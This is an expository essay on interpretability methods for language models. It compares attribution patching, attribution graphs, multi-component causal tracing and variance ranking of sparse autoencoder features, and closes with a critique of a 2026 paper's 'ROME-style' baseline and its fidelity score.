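Marks and colleagues found ordinary attribution patching accurate for most SAE features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Those layers are important for facts, since the model is still processing the subject's name there. Integrated gradients fixed much of this problem but took more compute, because each point on the integration path needs its own gradient. Two features also can't share a calculation if one feeds into the other, so the compute grows with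 the depth of the model. Zhang and Wang put it at about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters.

**Attention saturation** is a more specific fault. The softmax function, which turns similarity scores into attention weights, is almost flat where a weight is near 0 or 1. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.998 and the patch lowers its similarity score by 8, which cuts the weight to 0.119. The slope at the starting point is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a drop of 0.02, but the real drop is 0.88. Attribution patching relies on this estimate, so it would miss a query or key that controls where the head attends.

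Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. This corrects the scores of queries and keys, but the score of a feature in the residual stream, which influences many of them at once, still relies on the ordinary gradient.

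They also describe an error that occurs when a component has two opposing effects. Suppose a neuron raises the right answer's score by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the linear estimate overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.02, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. To catch such cases, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries one of the two effects stops them from cancelling.

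**Relevance-based rules** change how the backward pass itself works. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, multiply the change in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks, instead of by the gradient. That method passes the output backwards through the model and divides it among the inputs of each layer, with rules meant to keep the total the same. In a transformer, this largely means treating the awkward parts of each nonlinear step as constants:

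- In layer normalisation, the rule fixes the number that the layer divides by.
- In attention, it fixes the attention weights.
- In the common activation function GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, it fixes Φ(x).
- Where the model multiplies two signals together, it gives each of them half the credit.

The GELU rule can keep a neuron in the ranking when the gradient would miss it. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and its slope is almost zero at the bottom of the dip, near x = −0.75. If a patch raises the input from −0.75 to 2, the output rises by about 2.12, but the gradient predicts almost no change. RelP uses Φ(−0.75), which is 0.227, in place of the slope and predicts a rise of 0.62, which is still far too low but no longer close to zero.

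RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching, and on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, it agreed far better with real activation patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large (a correlation of 0.956 against 0.006). But RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so its scores leave out any effect a component has by changing where a head attends. Kramár and colleagues' correction is meant to recover that kind of effect, so the two corrections are not interchangeable.

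Estimates are probably best used to decide what to test. Kramár and colleagues go down the ranking and run real activation patching on each component, which quickly shows which scores were inflated. A component like C is harder to catch because it ranks too low to be tested. To account for such components, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and use the results to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

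### Linking features into a path

Marks and colleagues build a sparse feature circuit to show how features affect one another, which a ranked list doesn't do. They keep the features and error terms whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, estimate the effect that passes along each connection between them, and drop the weak connections.

One of the circuits found by Marks and colleagues explains how Pythia-70M chooses between "has" and "have" after "The girls that the teacher sees". Some features detect that "girls" is plural and promote plural verbs. Others detect where the clause about the teacher begins and ends, and help carry the plural past "teacher". The circuit has 86 nodes and accounts for only about 21% of the model's performance on the task. They kept it small so that they could label every node by hand.

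Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a different approach, the attribution graph. They replace SAEs with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP instead of rebuilding a single activation. Their version reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they then:

1. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's features, and add error terms so that the result matches the original model exactly on that prompt.
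2. Fix the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to the input of each later feature and to the output.
4. Prune the graph, which with their default settings removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

After step 2, the only nonlinear parts left are the features' own activation functions. A feature's input is therefore a sum over the earlier nodes, where each node contributes its activation times a fixed weight. If a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "basketball" feature is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the "basketball" feature's input.

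One example of factual recall is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which an 18-layer model completes with "basketball" with 65% confidence. The graph for this prompt has two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. The other starts at the name and goes through features related to basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". "Basketball" ranks highest because both paths support it. Some features for Jordan also affect the output directly through attention, without passing through another MLP.

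Ameisen and colleagues tested the attribution graph by intervening on the features in the original model. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller one on the other group, as expected if the two paths are parallel. Causal tracing would damage only the name, so it would mainly reveal the path that starts from the name. An attribution graph needs no corrupted prompt, so it can also show what the two runs in causal tracing have in common.

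Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the features represent the state, because the intervention produced a specific new answer rather than just disrupting the old one.

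Hanna and colleagues describe the connections in an attribution graph as exact, whereas those in a sparse feature circuit are estimated from gradients, but the exactness holds only for a simplified model with fixed attention. The graph can show that attention moved information from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed in their interventions, so those tests couldn't reveal what the simplified model leaves out. This limits what the graphs can explain about facts, because causal tracing found that attention dominates the late site. Large error terms can hide other steps. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes.

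### Searching for sets of components

All the scores so far measure the effect of changing one component at a time. As with Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gates, this can miss components that matter even when every measurement is exact. If two components both supply "Seattle" and either is enough, corrupting one alone has no effect, so both score zero. Better gradients wouldn't help, because zero is the correct effect of corrupting either component alone.

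Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for sets of components instead. They found pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Small whose joint effect on measures of gender bias differed from the sum of their separate effects, in some cases upwards and in others downwards. They put corrupted states into the clean run, so for facts their measure is the probability that the right answer loses:

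ℓ = P_clean(o) − P_patched(o)

The goal is to find the set of at most S components that maximizes ℓ on average. Trying every set is infeasible because GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, which allow about 1.6 × 10²⁴ different sets of ten.

Yan and colleagues make the problem manageable by letting a component be partly corrupted. Each component i gets a number q_i between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

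(1 − q_i) × (its normal output) + q_i × (its corrupted output)

Because q_i can vary smoothly, gradient descent can adjust all the numbers at once. It minimises

1 / (1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ q_i + λ₂ Σ q_i(1 − q_i)

The first term falls as the chosen components do more damage to the answer. The second discourages choosing many components. The third is zero when q_i is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes each component towards being fully included or excluded. The method starts with weak penalties and strengthens them gradually, which gives it time to find useful combinations before it discards their members. It stops once at most S components have a q_i above 0.5.

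The natural comparisons for the new method are ranking components by their individual effects and a greedy search, which adds the most helpful component at each step. On attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, the new method found sets with larger joint effects than the ranking did. It nearly matched the greedy search and ran 229 times faster. Gender bias in the same model also appeared to be in different places depending on the method, with the ranking mostly choosing neurons in later layers and the new method choosing more in the first layer. On facts from CounterFact, the new method's sets of neurons again weakened the right answer more than the ranking's did.

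A large ℓ is evidence that the answer depends jointly on the chosen components. Yan and colleagues read it as a sign that these components are crucial for retaining the knowledge, which is less well supported because corrupting many early neurons could also stop the model from reading the name. The search doesn't guarantee the best set or show what each member contributes, and if a model has several redundant routes, quite different sets might score equally well.

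They tested attention heads and neurons, not SAE features. In principle, the same procedure could give each feature its own q_i and mix its clean and corrupted activations, leaving the reconstruction error in place. But when they pooled individual neurons with attention heads, the search selected almost only neurons, partly because there were so many more of them, and they had to group the neurons by layer to get a useful result. A search over features and heads together could easily have the same problem, since there are 16,000 features at every layer.

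## What does ranking features by variance measure?

Variance ranking orders the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how much their activations vary across a dataset. At least one 2026 paper reports it as a "ROME-style" baseline, although it involves no editing, corruption or restoration. The procedure is short:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and use the SAE to convert the recorded states into feature activations.
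2. Reduce each feature to one number per prompt, such as its activation at the last token or its highest activation at any token.
3. Calculate the variance of these numbers, which is their average squared distance from their mean.
4. Sort the features by variance and keep the top k.

Magnitude ranking follows the same steps but uses the average activation in step 3. The table compares both methods with causal tracing as Meng and colleagues ran it, using ten draws of noise.

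| | Causal tracing | Variance ranking | Magnitude ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | Hidden state, or a window of MLP or attention outputs | Feature | Feature |
| Token position | Each position gets its own score | Pooled, or chosen in advance | Pooled, or chosen in advance |
| Known right answer | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Corruption | Noise on the subject | None | None |
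| Model's output | The score is a change in the answer's probability | Ignored | Ignored |
| Runs for 300 eight-token prompts in GPT-2 XL | About 1.15 million | 300 | 300 |

The difference in units matters least, since we can also trace features or rank neurons by their variance. The more important difference is that neither variance nor magnitude depends on the model's output. If we replaced every layer after the SAE with random numbers, both rankings would stay the same.

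Ranking features by variance can also give a different order from ranking them by magnitude. Suppose a feature has activation a on a fraction p of the prompts and 0 on the rest. Its mean is pa and its variance is p(1 − p)a². A feature that is always on at 5 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 0. A feature that reaches 20 on 1% of prompts has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 3.96, while one that reaches 2 on half of them has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Ranking by variance therefore places the rare, strong feature above the common, weak one, and ranking by magnitude reverses that order.

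### Change times sensitivity

Changing a feature affects the output by roughly the change in the feature's activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. Attribution patching gets this sensitivity from the gradient. Variance measures only the typical size of the change in activation.

The link is exact in a simple case. Take a dataset of two prompts, one clean and one corrupted. A feature's variance over the pair is

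(z_clean − z_corr)² / 4

so variance ranking orders features by the size of the change that attribution patching would multiply by the slope. Leaving out the slope is harmless if it has the same size for every feature. Otherwise the order can be badly wrong.

This example uses 300 prompts and two features, with invented slopes. A format feature responds to a prompt's layout and takes the values 0 and 5 equally often. A subject feature responds to the Space Needle, which appears in one prompt.

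| | Format feature | Subject feature |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5 on 150 prompts, 0 on 150 | 10 on one prompt, 0 on 299 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 0.033 |
| Variance | 6.25 | 0.33 |
| Slope of the logit difference | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Drop in the logit difference from removing it, where it is active | 0.05 | 4.0 |

The format feature has about 19 times the variance of the subject feature, so ranking by variance puts it first, as does ranking by magnitude. But if the model's logit difference for "Seattle" over "Paris" is 3, removing the subject feature changes the answer, while removing the format feature has little effect on any prompt.

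Some of this problem comes from averaging over a dataset. Even if we measured every effect correctly, the mean over the 300 prompts would still rank the format feature first, at 0.025 against 0.013 for the subject feature. The root mean square would rank the subject feature first, because squaring gives large effects more weight. Causal tracing avoids the problem for a single fact by scoring each prompt separately.

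Real features can be just as specific. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines GPT-2 features that activate when a particular name correctly completes a sentence. Removing one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was correct, and had almost no effect on other prompts. But these features were less decisive than the invented one. The average logit difference was 3.71 before any were removed, and the model still completed 98% of prompts correctly after fifteen were removed at once.

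Features that follow the format are also common. In their study of multiple-choice questions, Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured how strongly each feature depended on the prompt template, the letter of the right answer, the order of the options, and the text's topic or length. A feature failed the check if it scored high on any one of these four measures. They adapted an earlier error-prediction method for comparison, and 95.5% of the features it selected failed. The check is strict. If the cut-off is the top fifth on each measure, and the measures are unrelated, 59% of features would fail by chance. Even so, in a dataset that mixes templates, any feature that tracks the template would have a high variance, whether or not it affects the answer.

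We can reduce this problem by using the same format for every prompt, such as "[landmark] is in the city of". Features that track the format then have little variance. The remaining variation is mostly between landmarks, which is closer to what tracing with swapped subjects measures. Ranking by variance on such a dataset also misses features needed for every prompt, such as one indicating that the answer should be a city, but so does tracing.

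### Changing a feature's units

A feature's variance depends on the scale of its activation, which can be arbitrary. The SAE rebuilds a state by summing each feature's activation times its direction, z_i d_i. Suppose we multiply feature i's encoder weights and bias by 10 and divide its direction by 10. If the SAE uses the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the activation becomes ten times larger and the product z_i d_i stays the same.

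For the subject feature above, this raises the variance from 0.33 to 33, well above the format feature's 6.25. The slope falls from 0.4 to 0.04, so removing the feature still lowers the logit difference by 4.0. The SAE's reconstructions are unchanged, but the variance ranking has reversed. Ranking by magnitude has the same weakness, though the score rises by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

The usual solution is to give every direction a length of one. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, reset the lengths after each training step. If an SAE's directions have different lengths, we can instead multiply each activation by its direction's length before calculating the variance. Either method makes the units comparable, but equal steps along two directions can still have very different effects on the output.

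### Where most of the variance is

Even when features have comparable units, a few may dominate the ranking for reasons that have little to do with the task. Delisle and Tan found that 70–99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction. This variance comes from "massive activations", which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These values can be nearly the same whatever the input, and they draw attention towards the tokens that have them.

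Each SAE spread this direction over 38 to 106 partly aligned features, about 1% of those in use. When Delisle and Tan retrained SAEs from different random starting points, at most 2.6% of these features reappeared. They didn't rank features by variance, but features that together rebuild most of the variance will probably rank near the top. A list of high-variance features could therefore differ greatly between two SAEs trained on the same model and data.

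Leaving out the first token may help. It reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Ranking by intervention doesn't automatically solve this problem. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. The partly aligned features also have components in other directions, which normally cancel out. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation, so the increase in loss is real but depends on how that SAE divided up the signal.

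To fix this, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the output afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

### What recordings can't determine

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that in general no statistic can recover a feature's effect from recorded activations, even if it also uses the recorded outputs.

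In a small example adapted from one of theirs, two activations, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every natural prompt. Model A outputs x₁ and model B outputs x₂. Every recorded activation and output is the same for both models, so any score computed from the recordings is the same too. But if we raise x₁ by 1 and leave x₂ alone, model A's output rises by 1 and model B's doesn't change.

The general result concerns the average first-order effect of an intervention:

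α = average over prompts of (edit × gradient)

Attribution patching estimates this quantity. If the average edit moves activations in a direction in which the recordings never vary, the recordings are compatible with any value of α, positive or negative. The proof assumes that nothing else we know about the model rules out any of these values. The proof applies to correlations and probes, and by implication to variance, which uses even less of the data.

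The condition held in their experiments, where about 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the recorded activations varied. That figure partly reflects small samples, since more prompts would cover more directions. They compared prompts in groups with the same task, answer and length, and no group had more than eleven prompts, while the models' states had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. Anyone with access to the model can still find the effects by computing the gradient.

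### Why a probe's prediction goes wrong

Variance doesn't predict how much the output will change, so Guo, Li and Chen studied a score that does. They fitted a linear probe that predicts the output from a feature's score at the last token, then used its slope to predict the effect of an intervention. They showed that the error has exactly three parts:

probe's prediction − α = curvature + omitted variables − covariance

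**Curvature** is the difference between the slope across prompts and the model's local slope. A line through widely separated prompts can be steep even if the output is nearly flat around each one. (Guo, Li and Chen call this term the Stein residual.)

**Omitted variables** are other activations that change with the feature in natural text but stay fixed during the intervention. In model B above, a probe on x₁ has a slope of 1 because x₂ always moves with it, but changing x₁ alone has no effect. The term also includes edits at tokens the probe doesn't read.

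Covariance arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it (the slope) vary together across prompts. For example, a feature might have an activation of 10 on a tenth of prompts, where the slope is 0.4, and be off on the rest, where the slope is zero. Removing the feature changes its activation by −1 on average, and the average slope is 0.04, so multiplying the averages gives an effect of −0.04. The actual average effect is −0.4, ten times larger. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so its covariance term is zero.

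The covariance term is especially relevant to rare features like the subject feature. In GPT-2, the covariance term was larger than the product of the averages for 52% of the feature–task pairs that Guo, Li and Chen examined.

### Tests on four language models

Guo, Li and Chen tested these ideas on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals, birthplaces and occupations. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate the predictions.

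Selected features were removed one at a time, and the actual change in the answer's log-probability was compared with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from the probe. Prediction errors are measured in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
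| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe predicted the correct sign less than half the time, but predictions of zero counted as wrong, so this doesn't mean it usually predicted the opposite sign. It used only the last token and therefore predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, removing the feature did not change the probe's input for 39–53% of the feature–task pairs.

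Reading all the tokens removed most of these zeros but didn't make the probes reliable. When Guo, Li and Chen averaged over positions, the probe and the gradient still had opposite signs in 34–54% of cases in GPT-2 and the Gemma models and about 16% in Llama.

The gradient predicted the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly, but when the steps were five times a feature's maximum activation, its predictions were off by more than half in most cases.

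In the comparison most relevant to ranking, Guo, Li and Chen selected sets of up to ten features on some prompts and removed them on others, for 28 combinations of model and task. The table shows how much larger the average effect was for sets chosen by gradient than for sets chosen by each observational score.

| Observational score | Advantage of gradient sets | Combinations where the gradient set had the larger effect |
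|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test between high and low outputs | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in mean activation between high and low outputs | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI, an importance score that allows for dependence between features | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

They planned this comparison after seeing their overall results, and the advantage over FDFI could be due to chance. The method also chose gradient sets to maximise the predicted effect, so those sets were likely to do well.

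They did not test variance as a score. The closest score they tested was probably the difference in mean activation, because it also favours features whose activations change a lot. It did better than correlation, which ignores the size of the activations, and in Gemma-2-2B it matched the gradient on average. This suggests that the size of a change carries some information about its effect, as we'd expect if size is one of the two factors. But the difference in means also uses the output to divide the prompts, which variance ranking doesn't do.

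An example from Guo, Li and Chen shows how much the output's sensitivity to different features can vary. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that FDFI ranked first changed the activations four times as much as removing the one it ranked 23rd. But removing the first-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Relative to the size of the change in activations, the output was roughly fifty times as sensitive to the lower-ranked feature. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

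### Testing magnitude ranking

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested magnitude ranking directly in *Beyond Input Activations*. They gave Gemma 2 9B Instruct questions about short passages and kept the questions it answered correctly. For each question, they ranked features by either average activation or activation times gradient, then set the top features to zero.

Removing the top ten features by activation left 91.8% of the answers exactly right, compared with 51.2% for the top ten by activation times gradient. Removing the top 30 left 75.4% and 37.8%, respectively. Ranking by activation did find features that mattered, since removing the lowest-ranked ones left at least 98% of answers right. But this is a weak comparison, because the lowest-ranked features by activation were barely active.

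In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) compared ranking features by magnitude with choosing them at random and found no clear advantage for ranking. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, and it doesn't produce text. They trained SAEs on its states and removed either the 50 features with the largest activations or 50 random ones.

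On Sudoku, removing the top features reduced the share of correct cells by 3.6 percentage points, and removing random ones reduced it by 3.4. On mazes, the share of valid paths fell by 3.0 points with the top features removed and 3.4 with random ones removed. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, both removals raised accuracy by about 1.3 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the model's computation is spread across its internal state and that the top-ranked features have no special role.

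Another explanation is that most of the damage came from the SAE itself. Rodrigues and Kang decoded the edited features and continued from the result, and they don't mention adding back the reconstruction error. If they left it out, both conditions included the same loss from reconstruction. This is more likely given how many features were inactive. Of 2,048 features, 704 never activated and another 1,095 activated less than 0.1% of the time. If they drew the random features from the full set, about 44 of every 50 would have been almost always off, and removing them should have done very little.

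Results from a second version of the model, trained with a fuller form of backpropagation, fit the same explanation. Removing the top 50 features lowered its Sudoku accuracy by 29.64 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 29.63 points.

The difference between the two conditions is more informative than either figure, since any shared loss cancels out. With 16 features, the top-ranked set did 0.95 points more damage than the random set (p = 0.0003). The difference was not significant with 32, 50 or 64 features. The features ranked highest by magnitude may therefore include a few important ones, but the study doesn't provide strong evidence for or against the ranking.

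*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses a better design for this kind of test. Its interventions add the reconstruction error back, and its random control features activate about as often and, on average, as strongly as the selected features. Any remaining difference between the two groups must therefore come from something else.

### When variance ranking is reasonable

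Variance ranking works well for discarding features. If a feature is off on every prompt in a dataset, its variance is zero and removing it can't change anything on those prompts. In an SAE like the one Rodrigues and Kang used, this would eliminate at least a third of the features without any interventions. A feature with the same nonzero activation on every prompt also has zero variance, so we should check a feature's mean before discarding it.

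Ranking features by variance is less reliable for choosing a short list, and wider SAEs probably make this worse. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared SAEs with between 16,384 and 1,048,576 features at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The number of features that activated regularly grew 15.6-fold, but the number whose estimated effect exceeded a fixed threshold grew only 4.35-fold, falling from about 2.1% of the number of regularly active features to 0.6%. Some of this decline may come from wide SAEs splitting one important feature into several that each fall below the threshold.

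Evidence from steering (adding feature directions to change a model's behaviour) also supports using activation scores as a rough filter. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied scores based on how activations differ between examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. Steering with the top-ranked features generally worked better than no steering. But when they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from the next 100, some of the 32 sets they made this way did better than the original top 100. We would expect a few sets to do better by chance if features near the cut-off are about equally useful, so the result mainly shows that the exact order there is a poor guide to which features are more useful.

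A feature's activations can also be a poor guide to how well it steers a model. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores. The activation score measured how well the feature's activations matched the words its direction promotes, and the effect score measured how well those words matched its effect on generated text. Features with high effect scores steered the model much better, while those with high activation scores were relatively ineffective.

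Variance ranking is also reasonable if the output is about equally sensitive to all the features. Equal sensitivity is most plausible for features from one SAE, at one token position, with directions of equal length, and less plausible across layers. Sarkar and Deka found that the attribution score needed to reach the top 2% of features was 20 times lower at layer 23 of Gemma-2-2B than at layer 1.

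Checking whether the sensitivities are similar requires the gradient, and multiplying the gradient by the change in activation gives the attribution patching estimate. This estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, while variance ranking takes one forward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so variance ranking uses about a quarter of the compute of attribution patching. That saving is small compared with the thousands of runs that causal tracing needs. Variance ranking is therefore most useful when there is no output to measure, for example when a researcher wants to know how a dataset varies before choosing a task.

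## What did the 2026 comparison with a ROME-style baseline show?

*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, March 2026) describes a method that graphs how SAE features depend on one another. The paper compares this method with three simpler ways of choosing features, using a new measure called the Causal Fidelity Score. The abstract reports that the graph method outperformed "ROME-style tracing", the paper's name for variance ranking, by 5.654 to 3.382.

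Meherab and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their baseline ranks features by variance and has no corrupted forward passes. This isn't causal tracing, so the result can't show how the graph method compares with it. The comparison could still show that the graph method is better than variance ranking at finding features that matter to GPT-2, but only if the score measures effects on GPT-2.

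### How they built the graph

The experiments used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and three datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science questions), StrategyQA (questions with unstated steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop) and LogiQA (logical reasoning about short passages). For each dataset, Meherab and colleagues:

1. Ran the model on 300 examples, recorded its activations at layer 12, and averaged them over the tokens of each prompt.
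2. Trained an SAE with 256 features that keeps the 13 largest activations and sets the rest to zero.
3. Kept the 64 features that were active most often.
4. Fitted a directed graph in which each feature is a node and each edge has a weight.

They repeated this with five random seeds, for 15 runs in total. They fixed the number of active features because the usual SAE penalty shrinks the activations, and the graph depends on their sizes.

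Averaging over tokens discards the position of each activation, so this design couldn't have found anything like the early site at the last subject token. The LogiQA prompts were also nearly empty. The procedure still produced a graph and a score from them, as it would from almost any table with 300 rows, but we can't learn much about logical reasoning from those results.

The graph comes from a linear regression:

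C ≈ CW

C has one row per example and one column per feature, and W_ij is the weight of the edge from feature i to feature j. The fit predicts each feature's activation as a weighted sum of the features that point to it. With no restriction on W, every feature could predict itself perfectly, so the method rules out loops by requiring

tr(e^(W∘W)) − 64 = 0

Here W∘W is W with every weight squared, e^(W∘W) is a matrix exponential, and tr sums the diagonal entries. The left side is a weighted count of all routes from a feature back to itself. For a graph with only two features, pointing at each other with weights a and b, the left side is 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero.

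The fitted graphs had 226 to 260 edges, or about four outgoing edges per feature. The fit selected these from 4,032 possible edges using 300 examples.

### Why an edge isn't a causal link inside GPT-2

Meherab and colleagues describe the edges as "learned causal dependencies between concepts". But all 64 features come from layer 12, and the model computes each state at that layer from the states after layer 11, not from other states at layer 12. If we changed one feature and reran the rest of the model, the other features at layer 12 would stay the same, except where their directions overlap with the one we changed.

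An edge between two of these features must therefore have another source. An earlier layer may have activated both, or prompts that contain one concept may tend to contain the other. For example, features for "planet" and "orbit" would probably be active on the same science questions, so a regression could predict one from the other very well even if GPT-2 never computed either from the other.

The direction of an edge is also doubtful. Suppose features x and y have variances of 1 and 4, a mean of zero, and a correlation of 0.5. With the usual squared-error loss, and leaving aside any penalty on the weights, the total error for each graph is:

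| Graph | Error in x | Error in y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edge | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| x → y | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| y → x | 0.75 | 4 | 4.75 |

The fit chooses x → y. If we measure y in units four times as large, its variance falls to 0.25. The total is then 1.19 for x → y and 1.00 for y → x, so the arrow reverses although nothing about the model has changed. With only two features, the arrow always points towards the one with the larger variance. More features complicate this, but the direction still depends on the units.

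Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, fitted the same kind of graph to SAE features from medical data (CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results). They standardised the activations first, which removes the dependence on units, but the two directions in this example still have the same total error. They call the graph exploratory and warn that its edge directions don't establish causation. Both points also apply to the GPT-2 graphs.

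### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

To score a feature i, Meherab and colleagues set its activation to zero in the table C and recalculate the graph's predictions for its children, the features that it points to. The feature's effect is the average change per child:

Δ_i = (1/|D_i|) Σ_j ‖(CW)_j with c_i = 0, minus the original (CW)_j‖₁

D_i is the set of children, j runs over that set, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute changes over all the examples.

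They then pair each feature chosen by a method (the target) with a randomly drawn feature and divide one effect by the other:

CFS = average over pairs of min( Δ_target / max(Δ_random, 0.001), 10 )

The floor of 0.001 prevents division by zero if the random feature has no children, and the cap of 10 limits how much any pair can contribute. Each run used 20 pairs.

| How the method chooses features | Name in the paper | Score |
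|---|---|---|
| Number of outgoing edges in the graph | CCG | 5.654 ± 0.625 |
| Variance of activation | ROME-style tracing | 3.382 ± 0.233 |
| Size of activation | SAE-only ranking | 2.479 ± 0.196 |
| At random | Random baseline | 1.032 ± 0.034 |

The graph method's advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.0001 after correction for multiple comparisons).

The formula for Δ_i simplifies a lot because the graph is linear. The prediction for child j contains feature i only through the term c_i W_ij, so setting c_i to zero changes the prediction on each example by exactly that amount. Adding up the examples and averaging over the children gives

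Δ_i = (mean absolute weight of i's outgoing edges) × (i's total absolute activation)

No experiment is needed to find this number, since both factors are known as soon as the graph has been fitted. Here are three invented features:

| Feature | Total activation | Outgoing weights | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 18 |
| B | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| C | 200 | none | 0 |

If A is the target and B the random feature, the pair scores 18 / 12 = 1.5. If B is the target and C the random feature, the ratio is 12 / 0.001 = 12,000, which is capped at 10. If A gained a third child with a weight of 0.03, its mean weight would fall to 0.21 and its effect to 12.6, so gaining a child can reduce a feature's influence by this measure.

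The researchers use GPT-2 only to record its activations, and never rerun it with a feature removed. Neither variance ranking nor the method it is compared with uses the model's output, and the score used to compare them doesn't either.

A feature could be essential to GPT-2's answer and still have zero effect in the graph. This would happen if it acted on the output directly, or if the features it influences were in later layers or outside the chosen 64. A feature could also get a high score without affecting the answer, as long as its activations helped the regression predict other features.

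### Which method the score favours

The graph method chooses features by their number of outgoing edges, and the score measures their effects along those same edges. As long as enough features have outgoing edges, every feature it chooses will therefore have a nonzero effect. Variance and magnitude rankings don't use the graph, so they may choose features with no outgoing edges, each of which adds zero to the average.

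To see how much this could matter, suppose half of the 64 features have no outgoing edges and the other half all have the same effect. A target with outgoing edges scores 1 against half of the random features and 10 against the rest, averaging 5.5, while a target without outgoing edges scores 0.

Choosing features by their number of edges would then give a score of 5.5, close to the reported 5.654, even though these features would have no more effect than any other feature with an edge, and only twice the average effect over all 64. A method would score 3.38 if 61% of the features it chose had outgoing edges, and 2.48 if 45% did. The whole gap between the graph method and the two rankings could therefore come from how often each picks a feature with at least one outgoing edge.

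The researchers also fitted and scored each graph on the same 300 examples. Some edges will reflect chance correlations in those examples, and these edges count fully toward the score. Scoring on new examples would remove this advantage, but the test still wouldn't involve GPT-2.

Significance tests don't help with either problem. The small p-value shows that the graph method's lead on this score is consistent across the 15 runs, as we would expect from a built-in advantage.

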